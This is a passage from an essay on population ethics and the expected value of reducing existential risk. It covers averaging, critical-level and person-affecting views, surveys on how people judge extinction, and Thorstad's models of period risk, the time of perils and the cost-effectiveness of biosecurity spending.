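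The averaging view has worse implications when lives are bad. If ten people live at −50, adding ten more at −40 raises the average to −45, so the view implies that creating people in torment would improve the world. Most specialists think this refutes the view. Mogensen and several colleagues found that other people are less sure. Their participants tended to approve of adding miserable people to concrete populations if this raised the average. The participants tended to disapprove, though only mildly, when asked about the same thing in the abstract.

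On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds a fixed level. If that level is 20, a life at 60 adds 40 and a life at 10 subtracts 10. The view avoids the repugnant conclusion while still adding up the value of separate lives, but it treats some lives worth living as bad additions. Creating 200 people at −20 lowers the total by 8,000 (200 × 40), while creating the 1,000 people of the drab future, each at 10, lowers it by 10,000. The view therefore leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, since it ranks creating 200 people whose lives are worse than nothing above creating 1,000 people whose lives are worth living.

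With a critical level, the value of a future also depends on how experience is divided into lives. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future economy in which copies of human minds often exist for only minutes or hours, to do a single task. Mogensen points out that such lives would probably fall below the critical level because they are so short. If the critical level is 20, one mind with a lifetime welfare of 60 adds 40. If the same welfare were divided equally among 1,000 short-lived copies, each would have 0.06, and together they would subtract almost 20,000. The largest estimates of the future assume digital minds that each live for a century, but on a critical-level view, a future with the same amount of happiness in much shorter lives could be a disaster.

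### Different people, different numbers

The simple person-affecting view gives all three futures a value of zero, because none is better or worse for the ten people who exist anyway. The view is appealing because it ties morality to people who can gain or lose. It also explains why hardly anyone feels sorry for the children they never had.

Parfit's objection, the non-identity problem, is about choices that affect who will be born. Which child a couple has depends on when they conceive, and a major policy changes when people conceive and whom they meet. Suppose our ten people can conserve their resources, which leads to the good future, or use them up, which leads to the drab one. After a few generations, the two policies would produce entirely different people. The people in the drab future have lives worth living, and conservation would have prevented their existence, so the wasteful policy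 is not worse for any of them. On the simple view, the two futures are therefore equally good. That is very hard to believe when everyone has a life at 60 in one and at 10 in the other.

The non-identity problem shows that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person, but this is not enough to show that extinction is a loss. You could accept that, when the number of future people is fixed, it is better if they have better lives, whoever they are, and still deny that there is any reason to have more people. You would then object to using up resources that future people will need, but not to a future without people.

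John Broome showed that this middle position is harder to state than it looks. Suppose a world contains one person, whose wellbeing is 5. If adding someone with a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, then this world is as good as one with two people at 5 and 5, and as good as one with two people at 5 and 6. The two larger worlds must then be equally good, even though the second is better for one person and worse for nobody.

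Defenders of the position usually reply that adding a good life makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good, so the two worlds cannot be ranked. This avoids the contradiction but has some strange implications, which matter most for the asymmetry.

### Whether the asymmetry favours extinction

Most people think that a couple has a strong reason not to conceive a child who would live in constant pain, but no similar reason to conceive a child just because it would be happy. This view is called the asymmetry, and the main reason to accept it is that it seems so obvious. But it appears to make extinction desirable. Nils Holtug imagines the last people on Earth deciding whether to have children. Among billions of descendants, a few would surely be miserable. If their misery counts against having children and everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, it would be better to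 have none. The mixed future in the table has a value of −2,000 for the same reason, even though nine-tenths of the people in it have excellent lives.

Mogensen thinks this argument fails because it assumes that something bad combined with something neutral must be bad overall, which people who accept the asymmetry already have reason to reject. If we again start with one person at 5 and add two people at 1, the larger world is not worse, because the added lives are worth living. Changing those two lives from 1 and 1 to −1 and 5 seems to be an improvement, since one person gains four units and the other loses only two. The result cannot be worse than the original world, because then the world with two people at 1 would be worse still, and it is not worse. So adding one miserable life together with one happy life need not make the world worse.

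Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things. It can also cancel out good things. A world with two people at welfare levels 6 and 1 seems better than a world with only the first person, at 5, because that person has gained and the extra life is worth living. But a world with both people at 5 is better still, since it has more total welfare and no inequality, and the neutrality principle implies that it is not better than the original world. So the world with 6 and 1 cannot be better than the original either.

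This lets the asymmetry avoid Holtug's conclusion, but it also makes it hard to say that survival would be better than extinction. Even if there were another strong reason to want humanity to continue, the neutrality of all the extra lives might cancel it out. The expected-value argument multiplies a change in probability by the value of the future, so it has no number to use if the future is neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good.

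David Benatar goes further and argues that even very happy people would have been better off never existing. He thinks that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. So compared with never existing, a life with any pain in it has a disadvantage and no advantage. Mogensen replies by comparing two lives, each with two stages. The first has mild pleasure and no pain, with wellbeing of 1 in each stage, and Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. The second has wellbeing of 5 in one stage and −1 in the other, and it seems better than the first because the extra pleasure easily makes up for the pain. If so, the second life cannot be worse than never existing, despite the pain.

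There is also an egalitarian argument for extinction. If it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, more births will make things worse in this respect. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and another has 20. Adding 998 more people at 20 raises the number of unequal pairs from one to 999. But it also creates 498,501 equal pairs, which an egalitarian could count as good. Even if equal pairs don't count as good, most egalitarians care about welfare as well as equality, so the extra inequality would count against a future full of good lives but might not outweigh them.

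### Averages in a crowded universe

In the ten-person world, the size of the future hardly matters on the averaging view. If the good future held 10<sup>30</sup> people instead of 1,000, the average would rise only from 59.9 to 60. So estimates of how many lives the future could hold would matter very little to anyone who accepted the view.

But the ten-person world leaves out everyone else. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that averaging gives very different results when there is a large background population, meaning all the beings whose existence and welfare do not depend on our choice. Past people and animals belong to it, and so do any distant aliens. Suppose that it contains *Z* beings with an average welfare of *z*, and that we can add *X* beings with an average of *x*. The average then changes by

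*X* × (*x* − *z*) ÷ (*X* + *Z*)

If *Z* is much larger than *X*, the denominator is almost the same whatever we do, so the ranking of our options depends on the numerator. The numerator is the critical-level formula with *z*, the background average, as the critical level. If *z* is zero, this is the total view.

If we add ten million animals at zero to the ten-person world, the drab future raises the average by about 0.001 instead of lowering it by 39.6. The good future raises the average by about 0.006, so it is six times as valuable as the drab one, as it is on the total view.

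Besides simple averaging, the result covers variable-value views, on which extra lives add value but less and less of it as the population grows. Several egalitarian views also turn into views that add up welfare while giving extra weight to the worse off, though at least one does not become additive at all. These results describe what happens as the background population grows without limit. Tarsney and Thomas can say how large it has to be for simple averaging, but not for variable-value views in general, since extra lives might keep nearly their full value up to an arbitrarily large population size. They leave person-affecting views for future research, so the result is no argument against someone who thinks that possible people do not count.

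The real background population is certainly large. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively assume that 10<sup>11</sup> wild mammals have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of that number are born each year. This gives a total of 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

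Even if we treat every one of those mammals as a mouse, and weight each one by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons so that it counts for less than a person, the total is still equivalent to about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> people, over a thousand times the number alive today.

They then apply this to extinction. In their example, ten billion people are alive now, avoiding catastrophe would add 10<sup>17</sup> people at a welfare of 2, and the background population has an average welfare of zero. They compare adding those future people with raising everyone alive now from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, adding the future people is only about twice as important on the average view. With a background population of 10<sup>13</sup>, it is about 4,000 times as important, and with 10<sup>20</sup>, about 40 million times, almost the same as on the total view.

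So the averaging view can make extinction an enormous loss, but once the future is much larger than the background, additional future people add almost nothing to that loss. With a background of 10<sup>13</sup>, the figure would stay at about 4,000 even if the future held 10<sup>30</sup> people instead of 10<sup>17</sup>. The full astronomical result requires a background larger than the future, which for the biggest estimates of the future's size would probably mean many other civilisations in the universe.

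The result also depends on how well the background population lives. If most of it consists of small animals with short lives, its average is probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative. But if it is mostly aliens who are much happier than our descendants will be, adding our descendants would lower the average, so an averager would have to consider extinction an improvement. Nobody knows which is the case. A large background population with an average of zero also brings back the repugnant conclusion, which some averagers hoped to avoid, because a big enough crowd of barely good lives is again better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

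An averager could escape all this by ignoring everyone our actions can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that we would then be trying to improve only our own part of the world, not the world as a whole. Two people in different times or places could also work against each other despite having the same values and information, because they would average over different populations. The first reply, which appeals to impartiality, should persuade only someone who already thinks that averaging over the whole universe is a sensible aim.

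### Reasons that do not depend on the number of lives

You can regret extinction without thinking that more happy people are better than fewer. Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out their full lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they now do. For instance, there would be little point in starting research on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop. Much of what we value depends on other people living after us, including people we will never meet.

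This gives the living a stake in the future, but most of the harm comes from knowing that the end is near. Torres, who also discusses Scheffler, treats the despair this knowledge causes as part of the badness of *going* extinct, so someone with an equivalence view can accept that it is bad. If the end came without warning, nobody would despair. The cancer research would still have come to nothing, which may be bad for the researchers even if they never find out, but not for the patients who were never born.

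Scheffler also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. In a passage Torres quotes, he says extinction would mean no more "beautiful singing or graceful dancing", and no more friendships or jokes. Johann Frick applies a similar idea to humanity itself. According to Mogensen, Frick thinks that humanity is valuable in its own right because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that the proper response to something valuable is to care whether it continues to exist. This would explain why many people want humanity to last for a very long time but don't want to fit as many people as possible onto the planet.

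Mogensen has two doubts about Frick's argument. First, Frick wants to combine it with the asymmetry, but greedy neutrality might neutralize the value of preserving humanity along with everything else. Second, it is not obvious that humanity deserves to be preserved for its own sake. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Anyone who wants to preserve valuable things as they are also has to consider the many other species that humans are driving to extinction.

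Extinction would also prevent us from finishing projects that many generations have worked on, such as completing a scientific theory of the universe or achieving world peace. Parfit also counted future achievements, but a longer history of achievement may not always be better. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement overall if he had stopped making films after *Apocalypse Now*. Thomas Hurka, who has developed the most detailed theory of this kind of value, thinks that averaging their value is more plausible for achievements than for welfare. He also suggests that the first ascent of a mountain is worth more than later ones, in which case a civilisation could run out of great things to do for the first time.

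These reasons can make extinction a serious loss, but they give much less support to the claim that the loss is astronomical. Ten million people might be enough to complete physics, and humanity would survive just as surely with a population of one billion as with 10<sup>20</sup>. Someone who relies only on these reasons can't simply multiply a small reduction in risk by the number of future lives.

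### How people judge extinction

Few people outside philosophy have a theory of population ethics, but experiments can show which considerations affect their judgements. Schubert and colleagues adapted a comparison from Parfit. Participants count as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they judged the difference in badness between 80% dead and everyone dead to be greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead.

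The main samples were 1,251 British adults and 855 Americans, each randomly assigned one of five versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras, another replaced death with sterility, and a third added the reminder of the long future. In the utopia version, that future had no war, crime or depression, though after the 80% catastrophe the population had to recover first. The team also gave the original and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

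| Version | British | American | Students | Risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking*

The zebra result suggests that people find it easier to think about the survival of a species when they are not picturing human victims. The utopia version had the largest effect, but it does not show that people were counting future lives, because it changed the quality of the future as well as its length. Participants were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which would have given someone who cared only about art and science good reason to change their answer.

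An earlier survey by the same team gives more direct evidence. Of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. But when the team asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. People who gave higher answers were more likely to think extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (0.22). Views on extinction correlated much more strongly with how good people expected the future to be (0.51).

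Coleman and colleagues later repeated the question of whether extinction would be bad, but not the comparison between 80% and 100%. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Only the duty to future generations comes close to counting lives that never begin as a loss, and even that may be a duty to protect the people who will exist rather than to ensure that anyone will.

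## How much future value is gained by lowering a risk

Even if lives that never begin count in full, the value of an action depends on how much it changes the chance that anyone will live them. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom took his estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth and imagined cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>. The expected gain is

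10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>

so a change in risk far too small for anyone to notice would be worth a hundred million lives.

Thorstad accepts the multiplication but thinks it is misleading. There will be 10<sup>16</sup> lives only if humanity survives for a billion years, so the 10<sup>−8</sup> must be a change in cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten million centuries. But for the most part, people alive now can affect only period risk, the chance of a catastrophe in their own century and perhaps the next few.

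If the period risk is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting ten million centuries, we need

(1 − *r*)<sup>10,000,000</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup>

which makes *r* about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad's working paper prints 1.6.) The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, about 90,000 times as high. No generation could bring the risk down that far alone. If ours runs a 10% risk, the next 100,000 generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

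This calculation exaggerates how hard it is to gain a hundred million lives, because extra lives count even if humanity lasts far less than a billion years. In Bostrom's scenario a billion people live in each century, so a hundred million lives is a tenth of a century's worth. To see what it would take to gain that many, we need a model of how the risks in different centuries combine.

### If the risk stays the same

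Thorstad develops a simple model of Ord's in *High risk, low reward*. Each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, each century carries the same risk *r*, and nothing after a catastrophe has any value. The future is then worth

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century this is 4*v*, and at 0.1% it is 999*v*.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks alone. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If we survive, we get this century's *v* and then face a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

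*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk has cancelled out. When risk is high, cutting it by a given fraction is more likely to save us, but there is less future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving this century's risk adds half a century's value, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Removing it entirely would add only one *v*.

If we measure cuts in percentage points instead, high risk makes them less valuable. Lowering the risk by *a* is worth *av*/*r*, so going from 20% to 19% gains 0.05*v*, while going from 2% to 1% gains 0.5*v*. Thorstad points out that people who stress how much danger we are in may be weakening the case for reducing it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in economics. Parents who care about their descendants can invest for a time after their own deaths, but extinction would leave no descendants to benefit. A higher risk of extinction therefore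 makes people more impatient and less willing to pay to prevent it.

We can now go back to Bostrom's example, where *v* is 10<sup>9</sup> lives. If risk is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> gains

10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives

To gain a hundred million lives, we would have to lower this century's risk from 20% to 18%. That could still be an excellent use of money, but the reduction is two million times as large as the one Bostrom described.

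### If the danger passes

All of this assumes that the risk never falls. Suppose instead that it is 20% this century and one in a million in every century afterwards. If we survive this century, we can expect a future worth about a million *v*. A 1% relative cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 19.8%, raises our chance of surviving by 0.002, so it is worth

0.002 × 1,000,000*v* = 2,000*v*

If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth 0.01*v*. The expected fall in later risk makes the cut 200,000 times more valuable.

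The time of perils hypothesis holds that risk is high now but will be low in later centuries. It reverses the effect of pessimism about the present, because if later centuries are safe, cutting this century's risk by 1% of its level is worth more when that risk is greater.

The dangerous period might last longer than a century. If it lasts *N* centuries, and *S* is the value of a future that begins when it ends, the formula in *High risk, low reward* is

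gain = *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*S*

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed *fv*. The second depends on our reaching safety, which quickly becomes less likely as *N* grows. The table applies the formula to a 1% cut in this century's risk, starting from 20%.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of one in a million |
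|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.2*v* | 2*v* | 2,000*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.04*v* | 0.28*v* | 270*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.05*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it will last a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

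### The price of a life-year from biosecurity

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to bring the world's health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank expected such standards to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the standards would cut the risk of extinction from disease by only 1%, because anyone who built a pathogen to kill everybody would probably design it to get past medical defences.

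They estimated the risk itself in three ways. Their first model uses a survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 2%. They used a range from 0.05% to 2% per century. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, extinction would cost 10<sup>16</sup> years of life. At the top of the range, the expected gain is

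0.02 × 0.01 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> life-years

which works out at 12.5 cents each. At the bottom of the range a life-year costs $5.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out background risk. People saved from a pandemic might still die in a nuclear war, so they cannot count on a million years. He first lets the 1% cut in biological risk apply to every century, while all other risks stay as they are. If *b* is the biological risk per century and *r* is the total, the gain is

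10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01*b* ÷ [*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)] life-years

where 10<sup>12</sup> is the number of life-years in a century with ten billion people. He then lets the cut apply to this century only, which reduces the gain to 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01*b* ÷ *r*.

| Assumption | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| A million years if the pandemic doesn't happen | $0.13 to $5 | $0.13 to $5 |
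| Background risk, with a cut in every century | $50 to $2,000 | $0.25 to $5 |
| Background risk, with a cut this century only | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |

*Cost per life-year in the first model. With a total risk of 1%, biological risk can be at most 1%.*

Some of these figures differ from Thorstad's because he put the bottom of the range at 0.5%, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.05%. At a total risk of 20%, his highest costs are therefore $200 and $1,000 instead of $2,000 and $10,000. The correction strengthens his case. He takes the best global health charities to cost about $100 per life-year, and at a total risk of 20% every figure in the bottom row is higher than that.

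The bottom row is also the fairest comparison, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of protection for only one century. In the middle row, every later century gets the same protection at no extra cost.

Their other two models use risk assessments of laboratory research and statistics on past wars and terrorist attacks. These models give much lower risks, so the cost per life-year is higher, between $18 and $1,600. With Thorstad's two corrections and a total risk of 20%, the range becomes roughly $36,000 to $3.1 million.

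But the original figure of 12.5 cents would be correct if surviving this century secured the next million years. An extra 0.0002 chance of survival would then be worth 0.0002 × 10<sup>16</sup> life-years, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated. Whether a life-year costs 12.5 cents or $250 therefore depends on how dangerous later centuries will be, and improving health systems does little to reduce that danger.

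### Reasons to expect safety

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea of a time of perils, thought that our technological power had grown faster than our wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will catch up by becoming more patient, prudent and united. *High risk, low reward* examines how much difference this could make. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people. If either began to care equally about everyone on Earth, the number of people it was trying to protect would grow less than sevenfold. That might lead it to take existential risk more seriously, but lowering the risk from 20% to one in a million would be a 200,000-fold reduction.

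Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic argument for the hypothesis. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible society moves workers and researchers from making consumer goods to making the world safer. In his model, existential risk may rise for some centuries, but then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but doubts it fits the risks that worry people most. Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas engineered pandemics and hostile AI would come from new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. And even if the best policy would end the danger, governments may not follow it, because each country pays for all of its own precautions and gets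 only part of the benefit.

Settling space would protect humanity from natural disasters, but Ord puts natural risk at only about one in 10,000 per century. A pathogen or a hostile AI could probably reach a colony on Mars. Settlements around other stars would be much safer because of the distances, but we probably won't have them for thousands of years. If the total risk stays at 20% per century, our chance of surviving three thousand years is about one in 800.

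These objections weaken the arguments that risk will fall soon, but they don't show that it won't. Thorstad himself calls the arguments inconclusive, and he leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, takes up that suggestion. It distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a dangerous situation does, from transition risks, which we face only while moving from one situation to another. Nuclear war is a state risk, because it could happen in any year that the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk. It could kill everyone, but if it doesn't, that danger may be over. Superintelligence might also be impossible, and whether it is possible does not change from century to century. The reply suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something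 will secure our long-term survival. If we give a 5% chance to the time of perils in the earlier example, a 1% cut in risk is worth at least 0.05 × 2,000*v*, or 100*v*.

The reply also points out that we don't know the annual risk of human extinction. The Stern Review, a report on climate economics for the British government, used 0.1%, which would give humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this figure is at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to 0.1% and 0.01%, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 18%.

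This is a good reason to expect a longer future, but it does not make a cut in risk astronomically valuable. In the simple model, a relative cut is worth *fv* at either rate, so it is still worth *fv* if we don't know which rate is right. The possibility that the risk is high now and will be low later makes a cut much more valuable.

Another online essay, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, argues that preventing near-term extinction mostly makes slightly longer futures more likely. If a pen disappears from your desk while you are out of the room, it is probably nearby and almost certainly not on Mars. Similarly, on this view, avoiding extinction in 2049 would shift most of the probability to futures that are only a little better, and hardly any to futures in which humanity fills the galaxy.

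That is roughly what happens when risk stays at 20%, since humanity then survives for only a few more centuries on average. But it need not be true in general. A young person who recovers from a dangerous infection usually gains decades of life, because the danger passes with the infection. The essay is right that most estimates simply assume humanity is in a similar position. Someone who thinks cutting near-term risk makes a vast future more likely needs a reason to think the main dangers are temporary.

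### More valuable centuries and longer-lasting cuts

The simple model also gives every century the same value, although later ones might contain more people with better lives. If the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, a relative cut is worth *fv*/*r*. At 20% risk, a 10% cut therefore gains 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5*v*. If it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, the gain is 60.5*v*.

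Growth matters far more when risk is low, because humanity is more likely to reach the valuable later centuries. If the risk is 0.02% per century and growth is cubic, cutting the risk by 10% is worth 75 billion *v*. *High risk, low reward* warns that even the smaller figures for cubic growth are too high unless the expansion starts soon.

Exponential growth in the value of each century can make the value gained by lowering a risk infinite. If the risk is 20% per century, this happens when each century is worth 25% more than the last, which is growth of less than 0.25% a year. Thorstad thinks that nothing can grow like this forever. If average income kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 110 centuries. A person with a million times more money also doesn't have a million times more wellbeing.

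A cut in risk might also last longer than a century. If we removed all risk for the next *N* centuries, we would gain *N* × *v*. If we cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every century forever, the gain would be

[*f*/(1 − *f*)] × *v*/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth about 0.56*v*, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45*v*. A 90% cut still leaves a risk of 2%, enough to end most civilisations within a few thousand years. The gain would be astronomical only if we removed nearly all the risk for a very long time.

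*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combines growth and lasting cuts in risk in one model. The model uses years instead of centuries and allows the risk to change over time in any way. In one example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which comes to 20% overall, and 0.01% a year after that. An action that halves the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year forever, the same action would be worth about 2.5 years.

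Muñoz Morán then compares the value of a more modest action across many scenarios. This action lowers the risk by 0.01% of its original level for five years. If risk and value both stay constant, it is worth a little over four hours of a world like ours. A time of perils raises this to about three days, and cubic growth without a time of perils raises it to four months. With both a time of perils and cubic growth, the action is worth about 54,600 years.

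The largest figures therefore depend on two optimistic assumptions. In these scenarios, a second dangerous period later would reduce the gain by only about a fifth, because humanity has a good chance of surviving it.

Making a risk reduction last longer helps most at first. In the scenario with a time of perils and cubic growth, extending it from five years to fifty multiplies the gain by ten, but extending it from fifty to five hundred multiplies the gain by only 2.4, since most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán guesses that the effects of real actions seldom last more than fifty years. Politics and technology change, and somebody else might have done the same thing a little later. For example, passing a law that would have passed four years later anyway makes a difference for only four years.

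### Events that would wipe out our influence

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, includes this kind of interference in a model of the far future. If we help humanity survive the next thousand years, a later event may still make our help irrelevant. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event. For example, a later catastrophe could kill everyone. Or a new civilisation could have arisen on Earth even if we had died out, in which case our survival made less difference than it seemed. If such events happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that our influence still matters after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

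Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life to people today, and the other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. In the version Thorstad describes, people then start settling the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending on survival has the higher expected value if *r* is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century.

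That speed is optimistic. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers need a thousand years to build up each new colony before they move on to the next star, five light-years away. The rate then has to be below about 0.145% per century. Both thresholds are far below the 20% that some pessimists expect this century, but far above one in a million.

The result is so sensitive to *r* because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. When settlement provides most of the value, the total is roughly proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes the future 10,000 times more valuable. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that *r* is 0.1% a year, but think there is a 0.1% chance that it is 0.01% a year. The lower rate still contributes about ten times as much to the expected value as the higher one.

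Tarsney therefore finds that uncertainty about *r* helps the case for protecting the far future. The case looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends on what he calls "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs".

### Replies to Thorstad

Mathers (2025) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, whether any leading longtermist had answered these arguments. One commenter offered Tarsney's paper as the standard response, although it is older than Thorstad's blog posts. Trammell, another commenter, thought that others had refuted all of Thorstad's important arguments before he made them. Trammell's main example was a donation to asteroid monitoring, which Greaves and MacAskill think does more good in the long run than the best health charity does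 in the short run. Another commenter replied with Thorstad's point about background risk, that asteroid monitoring may matter for only a few decades if AI is as dangerous as many longtermists believe.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, accepts that background risk makes lowering a risk less valuable, but doubts that the reduction is large enough to make it unimportant. If there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost completely safe, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us first, lowering a risk becomes only a hundred times less valuable. If there is even a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> happy people, the expected number is 10<sup>48</sup>. Lowering the risk by 10<sup>−20</sup> would then be worth 10<sup>28</sup> lives, or 10<sup>26</sup> after the hundredfold reduction.

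Thorstad calls this kind of reply the nontrivial probability gambit in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog *Reflective Altruism*. He complains that his critics assign a substantial probability to a claim he has challenged without giving much new argument for it. In a podcast interview quoted in the discussion that Mathers started, he adds that they treat each objection as if it were the only one. A longtermist might lower the estimate of future value by eight orders of magnitude because birth rates could stay low, and by nine more because the time of perils may never end, and say each time that the future is large enough to absorb the reduction. With Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> expected lives, the two reductions together would leave 10<sup>7</sup>, and a one-in-a-million cut in risk would be worth ten lives.

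But Thorstad's arguments do not justify giving up that many zeros. To lose nine over the time of perils, we would have to put its chance at about one in a billion, and he has argued only that the case for it is inconclusive. If we put the chance at one in a thousand, we lose three zeros. In the earlier example, a 1% cut in this century's risk would then still be worth about 2*v*, two hundred times as much as if risk were sure to stay at 20%. With ten billion people in each century, 2*v* is 20 billion lives. That is a very large gain, but much less than the 10<sup>26</sup> that Bentham's Bulldog gets from a far smaller cut. The difference comes almost entirely from a guess that there is a 0.01% chance that a future of 10<sup>52</sup> people is possible.

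## Total extinction compared with lesser catastrophes

Parfit's claim that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people assumes that the survivors of the smaller war would eventually rebuild, and that about as many people would live afterwards as if there had been no war. If the population instead stayed 99% lower forever, the smaller war would already prevent 99% of future lives. Extinction would then prevent only the remaining 1%, just as it would kill only the remaining 1% of people alive today.

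### Whether the population would recover

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, ask what economic models of fertility imply about recovery. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They grant that more good lives are better and that most lives lie in the far future, and they compare catastrophes by what they call the long-term value ratio:

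*ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost*

Extinction takes 100% of both, so its ratio is exactly 1.

A donor can use the ratio to decide where money would do the most good. Suppose that governments care only about people alive now and divide their spending sensibly among the risks. They will move money to whichever risk lets them save the most of these people per dollar, until the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number. Extinction would kill twice as many people as a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, so the last dollar spent on the lesser catastrophe must lower its probability by twice as much as the last dollar spent on extinction lowers the probability of extinction.

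Now suppose a donor who cares about all generations adds a little money to prevent the lesser catastrophe. If that catastrophe would halve the population forever, the money changes the probability twice as much as it would if spent against extinction, but prevents half the loss, so it does equal good. If humanity would recover enough that only 10% of all lives were lost, the money would still change the probability twice as much but prevent a tenth of the loss, so it would do a fifth as much good.

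If a pandemic killed half of humanity but left farms, factories and machines intact, each survivor would have twice as much capital to work with, so wages should rise, much as living standards rose in Europe after the Black Death. Alexandrie and Eden consider three models of what would happen to births.

In the social determinants model, the number of children people want depends on custom, and higher wages don't change it. After a catastrophe that halves the population, the population stays half as large as it would have been, at least until customs change. The ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.

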